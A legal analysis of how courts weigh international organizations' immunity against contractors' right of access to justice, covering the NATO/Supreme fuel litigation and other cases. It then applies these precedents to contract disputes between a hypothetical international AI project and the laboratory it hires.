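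He asked the Commission to add accessibility to the standards for tribunals, alongside independence, impartiality and due process. He cited a 2002 judgment in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that excessive court fees can deny access to justice. The drafters left Reinisch's list of standards unchanged. This omission could matter to small contractors. Granuco's share of the arbitration costs was more than its award and interest, so a contractor with a claim of that size may be unable to afford arbitration, even if the tribunal is fair. Such a contractor could still cite Guideline 11, which refers to making procedures "more widely accessible".

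His boldest proposal was that future treaties should grant immunity only on condition that the organization provides appropriate ways to settle disputes with private parties, and he cited Austrian and Swiss legislation as good examples. Where existing treaties lack this condition, he proposed that the organization should provide such procedures anyway. He used "should" deliberately, because he accepted that international law may not yet impose a general duty to do so where no treaty requires it.

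The adopted guidelines contain nothing like the condition for future treaties. That seems a missed opportunity, because the condition would have resolved the hardest problem in this area before a dispute arose. A judge would no longer have to choose between two treaties, since immunity would depend from the start on a reasonable alternative. Organizations might fear that courts would then examine their procedures in every case. Oyarzábal answered that good procedures protect immunity because they give national judges less reason to set it aside.

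Governments had already asked for a better balance between immunity and access to justice. Reinisch records that in the General Assembly's 2024 debate, Malaysia said organizations must not use immunity to obstruct access to justice, and Guatemala said immunity must never override it. States can add Oyarzábal's condition to a new organization's treaty whether or not the Commission recommends it.

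## How courts have applied the test to commercial contractors

A company can rely on the test from *Waite and Kennedy* just as an employee can, because Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects both. But judges have set immunity aside mostly for employees. Few companies have relied on the test, and most of them have lost. In company cases, some judges have accepted alternatives to litigation that another court would probably have found too weak for a dismissed employee.

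### NATO's fuel contracts

The largest of these cases concerned fuel for the war in Afghanistan. NATO took command of the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) there in August 2003, under a UN Security Council mandate. SHAPE, NATO's military headquarters in Belgium, oversaw a regional headquarters in Brunssum, the Netherlands, that bought fuel for the mission on SHAPE's behalf.

The supplier was Supreme, a group of companies in Switzerland, Germany and the United Arab Emirates. It worked under framework contracts from 2006 and 2007 and charged a price per litre that included a surcharge for costs other than the fuel. The countries taking part in the mission paid for fuel themselves, and Brunssum also bought some with money from a joint NATO budget.

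The contracts were governed by Dutch law but did not specify a court or include an arbitration clause, according to *The SHAPE v Supreme Litigation* (Gulati, 2020). NATO had agreed to use the International Chamber of Commerce for disputes under a similar contract with another supplier.

Supreme's contracts with NATO ended in 2014 without early termination. The two sides then disagreed about the final costs, as they might have after a termination. They had tried to prepare for this in November 2013 by setting up an escrow account, which normally holds money with a neutral party until it is clear who should receive it.

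This account was not very neutral. According to Rechtbank Limburg (2017), a judgment of the Limburg District Court, Supreme paid in five US cents for every litre its customers had paid for, but the money still belonged to NATO and those customers. A NATO accounting officer managed the account, and Supreme had to send its claims to a "Release of Funds" working group, whose members all had links to the two headquarters. In May 2014 Supreme's general counsel weakened the company's position further by writing that NATO could withdraw the money whenever it wished.

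These payments came to about $23 million, including interest. After NATO audited its charges, Supreme also put about $122 million into the account to refund overcharging in 2013. By then the group was suspected of large-scale fraud, and two of its companies settled with the US authorities in November 2014. De Brabandere writes in *Internationale bevoegdheid van de Nederlandse rechter en de immuniteit van internationale organisaties* that the working group approved no payments to Supreme, partly because of the fraud accusations.

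In March 2016 the bank in Brussels told Supreme that SHAPE wanted to withdraw about $74,000 to pay lawyers. The next month a Dutch judge let Supreme freeze the account as security for a claim of $217,857,167 in unpaid costs. Payments into the account had totalled about $145 million, enough to cover two-thirds of the claim.

Supreme sued SHAPE and the Brunssum headquarters in December 2016. Press reports put its claim at $432 million and NATO's counterclaim at more than $700 million. Members of the Dutch parliament asked the defence minister about these figures, but the minister would not confirm them while the case was in court (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2017).

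### The 2017 judgments

SHAPE's treaty states that it may "engage in legal proceedings as claimant or defendant". Lawyers have usually taken this to mean that SHAPE has no immunity from jurisdiction, according to Kelley Drye's *Dutch Courts Give Judgment on Immunities of NATO Supreme Headquarters* (2017). But on 8 February 2017, the Limburg District Court held that the clause did not settle whether SHAPE had immunity.

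The judges turned to unwritten international law instead. In *Spaans*, a 1985 employment case, the Dutch Supreme Court had held that an organization is in principle immune from suit in its host state's courts over disputes immediately connected with its tasks. The judges found that buying fuel for ISAF met that condition, so both headquarters had immunity. Kelley Drye describes the Dutch case law as fairly isolated, because the more common view is that organizations have no immunity without a treaty or statute.

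The district court then set that immunity aside. Supreme could pursue its claim only through the working group, and the judges did not regard a group of NATO's own people as a reasonable alternative. They also pointed to the other supplier's contract. They concluded that Supreme's right under Article 6 would be illusory without access to a court.

The other supplier's contract was probably Supreme's best evidence. NATO could hardly argue that independent dispute settlement would disrupt the mission if it had already agreed to such settlement in another fuel contract. A contractor with no arbitration clause should therefore find out what the organization has agreed with its competitors.

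In another ruling, in June 2017, the Limburg court lifted Supreme's freeze on the account and forbade Supreme to impose a new one. SHAPE's treaty expressly protects its funds from seizure, and the court found that SHAPE had not waived that protection or set the money aside to pay Supreme's claim.

The appeal court in 's-Hertogenbosch agreed fifteen days later. It held that a waiver must be express and come from a body with the authority to give it, so setting up the account was not enough. It added that creditors who choose to deal with a public international body can take their own steps to secure payment. Belgian courts later authorized enforcement of the Dutch decisions, according to *Supreme Site Services v. Shape (C.J.E.U.)* (2021).

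### The appeal court restores immunity

On 10 December 2019 the appeal court also reversed the ruling that had let Supreme sue. It held that the two headquarters had absolute immunity for their official activities, and that these included buying fuel for ISAF even though the contracts were commercial in form.

Supreme had argued that a country buying the same fuel would not be immune. The judges said this did not matter because the headquarters were carrying out an operation under a Security Council resolution. In *OSS Nokalva*, however, the US Third Circuit had seen no reason to give a group of states more immunity than each of its members.

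The Dutch judges then held that the immunity would stand even if Supreme had no other way to pursue its claim. This resembles the Strasbourg court's approach in *Mothers of Srebrenica*, but Supreme was only seeking payment under contracts that had ended. ISAF had closed five years before the appeal ruling, so a judgment on the unpaid costs could not have affected its operations.

The appeal court added that Supreme did have alternatives, because it could sue the countries that took part in the mission or go to the working group. Gulati argues that neither was reasonable. Suing the countries would mean separate cases in several legal systems, with possibly inconsistent results, and would leave the claim against NATO's headquarters undecided. The working group represented the other side in the dispute.

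Suing the countries could be a reasonable alternative where a country had ordered fuel for its own troops, because Supreme would be asking it to pay for its own purchase. The alternative is much weaker for fuel paid for from the joint NATO budget, because courts might refuse to hold member states liable, as they did in the Tin Council and Westland cases.

The working group is harder to defend as an alternative because no independent person would review a claim it refused. If such a group were enough, almost any organization could pass the test just by letting its own finance staff consider complaints.

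### The EU Court of Justice and the Dutch Supreme Court

The dispute about the frozen account continued after the freeze ended because Supreme was still under an order not to impose another. In February 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the case fell under the EU regulation that decides which country's courts hear civil and commercial disputes.

The EU judges held a hearing on 12 December 2019, two days after the appeal court had restored immunity in the main case. According to an account that Gulati quotes, they were surprised to learn of that decision and wondered whether an answer would still be useful.

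On 3 September 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the fuel's military purpose did not by itself make the purchase an exercise of public authority. It regarded the relationship between SHAPE and Supreme as one of private law, so the dispute could come under the Brussels I Recast Regulation. According to the American Society of International Law's summary, SHAPE's claim to immunity did not prevent a court from examining whether it had jurisdiction.

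That decision is of limited help to contractors because the EU court decided only which rules on jurisdiction applied. A Dutch judge who had jurisdiction under those rules could still find that SHAPE was immune. But a supplier can use the court's reasoning to argue that a purchase does not become an official act merely because an organization needs the goods for its mission.

De Brabandere criticizes this part of the ruling. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had stressed that the parties freely agreed their obligations on market terms after a tender. De Brabandere doubts that one can separate the fuel contracts from the operation they served.

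That objection has some force for fuel in a war zone, where a failed delivery could stop a patrol. It is less convincing once the supplier has delivered everything and is only waiting to be paid. It could also apply to nearly every purchase, since an organization normally buys what its work requires.

The Dutch Supreme Court returned to the main dispute on 24 December 2021. In the passage Reinisch quotes, it called the availability of reasonable alternative means a factor "of particular importance". The court added that if a claimant has such means, one can assume that immunity leaves the essence of the right of access to justice intact.

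This gives alternatives more weight than the appeal court did when it said that immunity would survive without any. But an alternative is still not compulsory, and much depends on how closely judges examine what the organization offers. Reinisch finds that Dutch courts usually examine this only lightly. This judgment did not refuse immunity, whereas Belgium's highest court did in *Siedler*.

Supreme could have complained to the European Court of Human Rights against the Netherlands. The court's *The Netherlands* (2026), a profile of notable Dutch cases updated in July, lists no such complaint, decided or pending. Supreme may still have filed one, because the court disposes of most applications with little publicity. In 2025, single judges rejected or struck out 238 of the 262 Dutch applications the court dealt with.

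### *Entico v. UNESCO*

Entico, a publisher, brought a contract claim against UNESCO in the English High Court. It argued that, under Article 6, UNESCO could have immunity only if there was another way to settle the dispute. On 18 March 2008 the court rejected this argument and upheld the immunity.

UNESCO's immunity comes from the 1947 convention on the UN's specialized agencies. The court reasoned that *Waite and Kennedy* did not apply because this treaty was older than the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds only a minority of the states that joined the 1947 treaty.

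The court was reasonably concerned that European states would be adding a condition to a worldwide treaty without the other parties' consent. If each region added its own conditions, UNESCO's immunity would vary from country to country. The problem is smaller for the European Space Agency (ESA), the defendant in *Waite and Kennedy*, because most of its members are bound by the same human rights treaty.

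But the age of the 1947 treaty does not explain why the United Kingdom may disregard a promise it made later. When a state makes two conflicting promises, the other parties to each can expect the state to keep it. A judge could have tried to reconcile the two promises by asking whether UNESCO had offered Entico a fair procedure, particularly since the 1947 treaty requires UNESCO to provide appropriate ways to settle contract disputes.

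Under the court's reasoning, an arbitration clause does not affect immunity. If immunity is unconditional, a judge need not decide whether arbitration is an adequate substitute for a court. The clause still helps a publisher because it lets an independent tribunal decide the claim, but the publisher cannot use a defect in the arbitration to bring the dispute back to court.

This would matter most if UNESCO refused to arbitrate. Unlike the French judges in *Boulois*, an English judge who followed *Entico* would probably not order UNESCO to name an arbitrator. The publisher would have to rely on an appointing authority, so the wording of an arbitration clause is especially important in England.

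### *Energies nouvelles et environnement v. European Space Agency*

When the company Energies nouvelles et environnement sued ESA, the Brussels court of first instance applied the *Waite and Kennedy* test, but very generously to the organization. On 1 December 2005 it upheld ESA's immunity because the company had one or more reasonable alternatives.

The court noted that Belgium's representative at ESA could raise the matter on the company's behalf, or the company could go to the agency's ombudsman. It acknowledged that neither was strictly a judicial or administrative remedy, but still considered them reasonable alternative means.

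Two years earlier, in *Siedler*, the Brussels labour court of appeal had rejected the Western European Union's appeals commission, even though that commission decided cases, which neither a diplomat nor an ombudsman could do for a company.

These two decisions are the clearest sign that a company may get less protection than an employee, but they do not prove it. They came from different courts, and *Siedler* carries more weight because Belgium's highest court upheld it, while the ESA judgment came from a court of first instance. The 2026 draft guidelines also weigh against the ESA judgment because they call for effective alternatives.

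The Paris Court of Appeal has since been much stricter with ESA. In January 2024 it refused the agency immunity in *X. v. ESA* because the claimants had no effective way to ask an independent court to review ESA's refusal to waive immunity. An ESA contractor without an arbitration clause could make the same argument, since the agency's own Council decides on waivers. A contractor with a working arbitration clause would find it harder to show that it had no remedy.

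### Companies and employees compared

| Case | Claimant | How the court viewed the alternatives | Immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boulois* (1998) | A party to a contract | UNESCO was blocking the agreed arbitration | Refused |
| *Siedler* (2003) | Employee | The appeals commission did not offer a fair trial | Refused |
| *Degboe* (2005) | Employee | No tribunal could hear the dispute | Refused |
| *Energies nouvelles* (2005) | Company | Diplomacy or an ombudsman was enough | Upheld |
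| *Entico* (2008) | Company | The immunity did not depend on them | Upheld |
| *Supreme* (2017) | Companies | The working group was not enough | Refused |
| *Supreme* (2019) | Companies | None was necessary, but Supreme had some | Upheld |

Companies have fared worse than employees in these cases, but the difference may have more to do with the contracts than with the type of claimant. Suppliers to international organizations usually have an arbitration clause, so most of them arbitrate or settle. An employee whom no staff tribunal will hear has no alternative to suing in court, and is therefore more likely to bring the kind of case in which a judge might refuse immunity.

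In 2022, Austria's Constitutional Court held that the immunity in OPEC's headquarters agreement was unconstitutional because OPEC gave its staff no suitable way to settle employment disputes. The same reasoning could help a contractor with nowhere to bring its claim, although the court considered only employees' disputes.

Courts do not always examine employees' cases strictly either. In 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the European Patent Organisation's immunity even though the ILO's Administrative Tribunal, which hears the organization's staff disputes, rarely holds oral hearings. It did so again in 2017, in a case about employees' right to strike. The UCALL Blog (2017) called the result open to criticism but praised the court's statement that immunity must not affect the essence of the right of access to justice.

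Henquet finds that lower Dutch courts fairly often put access to a court ahead of immunity when a claimant has no other remedy. The 2017 ruling for Supreme fits that pattern. A company that wins at first instance will therefore probably face an appeal, and it would be risky to spend money on the assumption that it will get a trial.

Some courts have protected commercial claimants on grounds that would apply equally to employees. In 1982 Italy's highest court allowed the Food and Agriculture Organization to be sued by its landlord, relying partly on everyone's right under the Italian constitution to go to court to protect their legitimate interests. In 1999 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that the Arab League had absolute immunity only as long as it had a procedure for disputes with private parties, whether suppliers or employees.

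Swiss judges also applied the test used for employees to a group of companies in *Consortium X v. Switzerland* (2004). They upheld an organization's immunity, but only after finding that the available remedies met human rights standards.

### What made a difference

A real offer of arbitration is probably the best defence an organization has, as *Klausecker* showed. Supreme's contracts had no arbitration clause, so the district court could compare them unfavourably with the other supplier's.

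If the network company's contract had no arbitration clause, the company should propose arbitration in writing before it sues, and the proposal should include a neutral appointing authority and a reasonable timetable. The organization would then have to accept or, by refusing, give the company evidence that the company had no alternative to a court.

The appeal court in *Supreme* counted claims against other defendants as alternatives to suing the organization, as the Strasbourg court had in *Waite and Kennedy*. A judge should ask whether the other defendant owes the same debt, because otherwise the claim is not an alternative. The network company would have only one customer, so this argument would not work against it unless a member state had guaranteed the organization's payments.

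**Closeness to the mission.** The Dutch appeal court gave great weight to the Security Council's authorization of ISAF. An organization cannot easily make the same argument about a contract for office computers.

### Whether large contractors should get less protection

The size and experience of the contractor may also affect the result. Gulati suggests that the appeal court accepted such weak alternatives because Supreme was a sophisticated commercial party that had entered the contracts voluntarily. Supreme probably had some bargaining power. In 2017 the Dutch defence minister told parliament that the ministry might use the group again despite the fraud allegations, because few suppliers in the world could work in such places.

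The best argument for giving such a company less protection is that it can charge for the risk of being unable to sue. Suppose a contractor would do a job for $100 million if it could sue, but asks for $103 million because it can't. If the organization later refuses to pay and a judge sets immunity aside, the contractor gets a trial as well as the extra $3 million it charged for giving one up. It could also have asked for an arbitration clause, a bank guarantee or payment in advance. A dismissed secretary could do none of this and may have lost their only income.

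This argument is strongest when the contract expressly preserves the organization's immunity, as in the Sacks case. Supreme's contracts did not specify a forum for disputes, but the parties chose Dutch law, which suggests that they expected someone to apply it.

Inferring too much from that silence would also be unfair. The Dutch appeal court required an express waiver of immunity before Supreme could freeze NATO's account, and a contractor should not lose its right to a hearing by implication either.

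A large company may have less freedom to negotiate than its size suggests, because the organization often writes the terms before it invites bids. A bidder that adds $3 million to its price for legal risk may lose to one that ignores the risk. Adding an arbitration clause would cost the organization very little by comparison. NATO had already accepted a similar arrangement with Supreme's competitor.

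A contractor's bargaining power is more relevant to how good the alternative should be than to whether there should be one. A judge could reasonably expect Supreme to accept a private hearing, a short deadline for claims or a high arbitration fee, even if the same terms would be unfair to a clerk. But none of those terms would have left NATO's own staff to decide whether NATO owed the money.

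## The legal position of a laboratory working for an international AI project

As of December 2026, no international organization develops frontier AI through contractors. But researchers have published plans for one, and it could have the same kinds of disputes with an AI developer that NATO had with its fuel supplier. Suppose governments created such an organization (the project) and it hired a developer in one of its member states (the laboratory). If the project ended the contract, the laboratory's options would depend on the project's legal form and on whether the laboratory belonged to a state.

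The closest real initiative is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven countries, including France, Germany and Poland, launched with the European Commission on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a plan to create a research laboratory by combining public computing capacity with private investment. It should start operating in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. EFAI intends to hire its own researchers, whereas the published plans envisage depending on an outside laboratory.

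In September 2026, 22 political leaders asked UN members to explore a new global institution for frontier AI. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the institution would set standards and enable verification, not build models. If it became part of the UN, a company it hired to test models would probably have to accept the UN's General Conditions.

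### The published proposals

Many of the plans use the name of CERN, the physics laboratory that kept its immunity in the *Fougerolle* case. A contractor can infer little from the name. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identified five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and found no consistent view of its form, function or purpose.

In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the research organization Forethought tentatively favours a project led by democratic countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Its draft treaty would create an intergovernmental organization modelled on Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites. The organization would hire one or more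 companies as contractors, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and would own the resulting models and other intellectual property.

The United States would have 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founding members would share 15 per cent. Votes would be proportional to equity, except that companies that bought shares would have no vote. Choosing a laboratory would require two-thirds of the votes, but the draft does not list ending a laboratory's contract among the major decisions. On a literal reading, the United States could end the contract alone but would lack the votes to hire a replacement. A laboratory could argue that dismissing it is also a decision about who develops the AI, and so should also require two-thirds of the votes.

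The draft's limit on training could hurt a terminated laboratory more. Member countries would agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval. The laboratory would therefore need its former customer's permission to train another model of that size, whereas a fuel company that loses a UN contract can sell its fuel to someone else. An award of unpaid fees might cover only a small part of the laboratory's loss.

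The draft treaty contains nothing on immunity or on disputes with contractors. The project would still have immunity in some countries, because some courts recognize it without a treaty clause, as the Dutch courts did for NATO's headquarters. In the United States, the President could designate the project under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, but it would remain open to many commercial claims. Negotiators would very likely add an immunity clause anyway, since most organizations have one. A laboratory that expects to work for the project should therefore try to influence the treaty before it negotiates a contract.

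The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European institution costing €30–35 billion over its first three years. Some of its researchers would work in-house, and others in universities and companies on programmes modelled on those of ARPA, the American defence research agency. The Centre expects many of these programmes to be risky and accepts that only a few may succeed. The institution would therefore probably end contracts early as a matter of routine, and it would need a cheap way to settle small disputes as well as a court or tribunal for large ones.

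The Centre commissioned a comparison of six legal models, including the original CERN. The Centre prefers a joint undertaking, a body that the EU sets up for research with public and private partners. It thinks a treaty organization would take too long to create. The EU's joint undertaking for supercomputers, by contrast, was operating ten months after it was proposed. The Centre's chapter on legal form covers hiring, funding, commercial work and membership, but not immunity or disputes. A joint undertaking would also give contractors much better access to a court than CERN's legal form does.

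The 2023 TIME article *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* proposes MAGIC, an international facility that would take over AGI development from private firms and have exclusive rights to high-risk research. Private developers would have no contract with MAGIC, so if a company had to stop its research, its complaint would be against the government that banned the work, not MAGIC. Its researchers might join the facility and take any later employment disputes to a staff tribunal.

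### Treaty organizations, EU bodies and companies

If the project were a treaty organization, its members could agree on how much immunity to give it. With the UN's wording, the laboratory would have to rely on arbitration and on the project's willingness to pay. With ESA's wording, the laboratory could enforce an arbitration award against the project's assets. ESA's wording would suit an AI project well, because the laboratory might be owed hundreds of millions of dollars and the project would still avoid trials in national courts.

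Governments that feared losing a race to AGI might postpone the dispute clause, so the laboratory could be at work before anyone had decided where it could bring a claim. Intelsat's founders signed their first agreements two years after the US Congress authorized the plan, but they agreed on arbitration only in a supplementary agreement almost ten months later, in 1965.

An EU joint undertaking lacks the UN's broad immunity from lawsuits. Under the EU's founding treaty, national courts can hear a contract claim against the Union unless the treaty gives the case to the EU's own courts. The parties can choose the EU courts by including what the treaty calls an "arbitration clause" in the contract. Despite the name, judges in Luxembourg then decide the case. The law that governs the contract still determines what each side owes.

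A creditor needs permission from the Court of Justice to seize EU property, and the regulations that create joint undertakings normally extend this protection to them. The laboratory would still be better off than a creditor of the UN, because a court would decide whether to allow the seizure. ESA's contractors can enforce awards without permission, but they must first pay for an arbitration.

EFAI is an example of the third form, an ordinary legal entity without an international organization's immunity. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the participating states are preparing a European digital infrastructure consortium to pool their computing capacity. The consortium will be the shareholder of a non-profit European company, which will employ the researchers, choose the projects and allocate the computing time.

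A supplier could sue that company in a national court, as it could sue any other business. The EU's rules for these consortia also leave most disputes with outsiders to the courts of the country where the consortium has its seat. The supplier would need to check whether the company or the consortium signed its contract, because a shareholder is not normally liable for a company's debts.

A supplier would also need to check whether the company had any money. EFAI's private partners have promised €800 million over five years, part of it as computing time and engineering support, but they have not disclosed how much will be cash. The seven states are considering contributing 100 million hours of graphics-processor time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 processors running continuously. A supplier that won €50 million in court could seize a bank account, but it could hardly sell time that a government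 had reserved on a public supercomputer.

If the company could not pay its debts, its creditors could ask a court to open insolvency proceedings. The International Tin Council's creditors tried this against the Council and failed because it had immunity. The company's creditors might recover only part of what they were owed, but an independent person would take control of the company's assets and divide the proceeds among them.

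AMD, an American chip maker, and Schwarz Digits, a German technology company, are among EFAI's founding partners. If either stopped providing the computing time it had promised, the EFAI company would instead be the claimant, and neither side would have immunity.

### Government laboratories, site operators and private companies

**A government laboratory** may be part of a ministry or a separate public body. If it is part of a ministry, the state itself is the contractor, and the dispute is between an international organization and one of its members. The two parties would probably negotiate first, and they could use a dispute clause in the founding treaty if the disagreement was about the treaty.

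State immunity could protect such a laboratory from a claim by the project in another country's courts. In countries that follow the restrictive rule, this protection would probably not cover a contract to sell research, because companies sell research too. Collecting an award from a state would be harder than bringing the claim. If the project also had full immunity, either side could win an award it couldn't enforce.

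A member state has other ways to get its money, such as withholding part of its annual contribution to the project, although it might then be in breach of the treaty and lose its vote. A private company has no comparable leverage. However, a treaty that bars claims by members, as the World Bank's does, would prevent a laboratory inside a ministry from suing, but not a private competitor.

**Companies often run government sites** in the United States. The Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors operate all but one of them. If the project ordered research from such a site, the operator would have to establish whether it had signed the contract for itself or on the department's behalf. If it had signed for itself, it would normally have no state immunity, and it could claim its own unpaid fees.

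The government would still own the buildings and most of the equipment. Under terms like the UN's, the project could demand material the operator had acquired for the work, but the operator could not hand over computers that belonged to the department. The operator might also have trouble following the UN's rule against taking instructions from outside authorities, because the department's security officials would instruct it every day. A sensible contract would list these instructions as exceptions.

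The operator would have an advantage over most contractors because losing the project's contract would not end its separate contract to run the site. It could move its staff to government work while it pursued the claim.

A private company has the simplest legal position and often the weakest. It has no immunity, so the project can sue it in its home courts and seize its assets. Whether the company can sue the project depends on the project's legal form and the contract.

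The table shows where each kind of laboratory could bring a claim for unpaid fees. It assumes that the contract contains an arbitration clause only if the project has immunity.

| Form of the project | Government laboratory | Company running a government site | Private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty organization with full immunity | Arbitration or talks between governments; no enforcement in court | Arbitration for its own fees; no enforcement in court | Arbitration; no enforcement in court |
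| Treaty organization with ESA's exception | Arbitration; a court can enforce the award | Arbitration for its own fees; a court can enforce the award | Arbitration; a court can enforce the award |
| EU joint undertaking | A national court, or the EU courts if the contract names them | The same courts, for its own fees | The same courts |
| Company or consortium under national law | A national court | A national court, for its own fees | A national court |

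Getting a decision and collecting the money depend more on the project's legal form than on the laboratory's. The laboratory's form mainly affects whether its government is already involved in the dispute and whether the project can collect if it wins.

### When the home state can take up the claim

A private laboratory can also ask its government for help. Under the doctrine of diplomatic protection, a state may present a national's claim for injury as its own. Reinisch includes this among the ways of settling disputes between private parties and international organizations. In the best-known example, which did not involve a contractor, the UN agreed in 1965 to pay Belgium $1.5 million to settle claims by Belgians over injuries and damage during the UN's operation in the Congo.

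A government would face several obstacles in doing the same for a laboratory. The first is that breaking a contract does not by itself break international law. If the project refused to pay an invoice because it thought the work was poor, arbitrators would normally settle the dispute. But if it refused to arbitrate at all, although its treaty required it to provide a way to settle disputes, the laboratory's home state could argue that the project had broken a duty to its members.

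The laboratory would normally have to try the available remedies before its state could act. It should therefore begin arbitration even if it expects the project to obstruct the case. If the project refused to appoint an arbitrator or pay an award, the state's claim would be stronger.

If an AI company has foreign owners, their state may be unable to take up the company's claim. In the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970), the International Court of Justice held that the right to protect a company generally belongs to the state where it is incorporated, not to the state of its shareholders. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London and belongs to an American company. If a British subsidiary had signed the contract with the project, the United Kingdom could take up its claim, but the United States normally could not, even though American shareholders would bear the loss.

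The government may also have been partly responsible for the termination. Under Forethought's voting plan, the project could hardly end an American laboratory's contract against the wishes of the United States. Washington would therefore probably have agreed to any termination, and would be unlikely to complain on the company's behalf. The British government, by contrast, might have good reason to contest the termination of a British laboratory's contract. It could not block the termination, because the eight smaller founders would hold an average of less than 2 per cent of the equity each.

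A clause in the founding treaty might let a member state start proceedings without taking over the laboratory's claim. Such clauses usually cover disputes about how to interpret or apply the treaty. Only states can be parties to a case at the International Court of Justice, so the treaty would have to provide for arbitration or, like the UN's immunity treaty, for an advisory opinion that both sides agreed to accept.

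A member would have a better case if the treaty promised it a share of the work. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Intelsat's first members were entitled to contracts in proportion to their investment, as long as their companies were competitive on price and quality. If an AI treaty contained the same rule and the project moved work from a competitive British laboratory to a more expensive American one, the United Kingdom could complain about its own loss. The remedy might be a larger share of future contracts, which might not go to the laboratory that had lost its work.

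Diplomatic protection is also discretionary. A government may drop a good claim because it wants the project's support on something else, and it can settle for less than the laboratory would have accepted. A laboratory should treat its government's help as a supplement to an arbitration clause. It could reduce the risk by getting its government to agree in writing to pass on any compensation.

### Comsat's management of Intelsat

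The Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat) is the closest precedent for a national company running an international technology project. The US Congress authorized it in 1962. Telecommunications companies owned half of its shares and the public owned the other half. The US President appointed three of its fifteen directors.

In 1964 the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and several European countries signed interim agreements creating Intelsat. Comsat managed the satellite system and hired other companies to develop the technology. A committee of members supervised Comsat's work. The United States began with about 60 per cent of the committee's votes, and Comsat represented it there, so Comsat helped to supervise its own work.

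Important decisions, including those on contracts, needed the American votes and another 12.5 per cent. If the members could not agree on a contract within 60 days, the additional share needed fell to 8.5 per cent. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the European members could delay a contract but not block it permanently. Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously.

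During this period, Intelsat had no legal personality of its own. The members owned the satellites jointly, and Comsat signed contracts as their manager. A satellite builder was therefore dealing with an American company that had no immunity, so its position was much simpler than that of a UN supplier. An AI project could use the same structure, with one laboratory as manager and others as its subcontractors. The subcontractors could sue the manager, but the manager would need a reliable way to recover from the project what it had to pay them.

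Comsat had better protection than an ordinary contractor because it had signed Intelsat's operating agreement as the American participant. Under the 1965 supplementary agreement, Comsat, the other participants and the committee could each take a legal dispute over the interim arrangements to arbitration. The permanent agreements of 1971 kept arbitration for disputes about the agreements themselves, but left disputes under a separate contract, such as Comsat's management contract, to whatever dispute clause that contract contained.

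Comsat lost its role through renegotiation, not termination for cause. The interim agreements had required the members to negotiate permanent ones, a concession the United States made in return for early control. The permanent agreements, which took effect in February 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent and transferred management to Intelsat's own staff, with a transition that lasted until 1979. The change does not seem to have led to any published arbitration award between Comsat and Intelsat.

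The long transition was probably a major reason for that peaceful ending. Comsat had about six years to prepare, compared with sixty days under the UN's standard terms. It also remained the American investor in Intelsat and could keep earning money from satellite services. A laboratory that needed the project's approval to train large models would have far less other income to rely on after its contract ended.

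Forethought's draft AGI treaty would also be temporary. Its members would have to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. A new treaty could move development in-house, as Intelsat's did, even if the laboratory had done excellent work. The laboratory's contract should therefore cover this possibility separately, with a minimum transition period and a payment for closing down its part of the work.

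### The Joint European Torus

The Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion experiment at Culham in England, is a better precedent for a project that works with a state laboratory. The European Communities set it up in 1978 as a joint undertaking under their nuclear energy treaty, the Euratom Treaty. The UK Atomic Energy Authority, a public body, hosted the experiment and supplied many of its staff.

Under Article 49 of the Euratom Treaty, national courts hear disputes involving a joint undertaking, unless the treaty places them under the jurisdiction of the Court of Justice. A builder with an unpaid invoice could therefore sue JET, a joint undertaking, in a national court, unlike a builder working for CERN.

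JET's best-known disputes were about its staff. People from the British authority worked alongside colleagues from other countries but remained employed by the authority on British terms. Most of those colleagues had temporary contracts with the European Commission, which paid considerably more. British staff asked the Court of Justice for the same status. In *Ainsworth* (1987), the court rejected their claims because it thought the authority's special role as host justified the difference.

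A second group of claimants won in *Altmann* (1996), where the EU's Court of First Instance found that circumstances had changed and the unequal treatment was no longer justified. The court annulled the Commission's refusals to hire them. In 2004, in *Sanders* and *Eagle*, it ordered the Commission to compensate other British workers for the pay they had lost because they did not have Community contracts.

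Unlike Waite and Kennedy at ESA, the JET workers got a decision on their status, because EU courts could review the Commission's actions. The remedy was still slow, as the first cases had begun in 1983. An AI laboratory that lends researchers to a project should settle in advance who employs them and who pays if a court later rules otherwise.

After the joint undertaking ended in 1999, the British authority operated JET under a contract with the Commission, and experiments continued until December 2023. The authority could take over because it already had the site and many of the staff. Under Forethought's plan, the project would own the models and, if technically feasible, divide the encrypted model weights among the founding members. A laboratory that lost its contract would therefore have much less with which to continue the work.

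## A termination dispute between an AI project and a laboratory, step by step

The following case is invented. On 1 January 2030 an international AI project hires a private laboratory for five years at $2 billion a year. The project is a treaty organization with the same immunity as the UN. Its contract uses the UN's General Conditions, plus a clause requiring the project to pay the laboratory's wind-down costs if it ends the contract when the laboratory is not at fault. On 1 May 2031 the project gives sixty days' notice, so the contract ends on 30 June, after eighteen months.

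The laboratory owns the site, employs the staff, and stores the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on its servers. This gives it much more leverage than the network company had, because the project cannot just bring in another supplier.

### What the project owes

When the contract ends, the laboratory has $120 million in unpaid invoices for about three weeks' work, and $90 million in wind-down costs such as severance pay and cancelled leases. If the project was entitled to end the contract without a reason, it owes the laboratory the total of $210 million.

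The laboratory argues that the project had promised it five full years. The remaining three and a half years were worth $7 billion, and the laboratory would have earned an 8 per cent fee on that work. It therefore claims another $560 million in lost profit.

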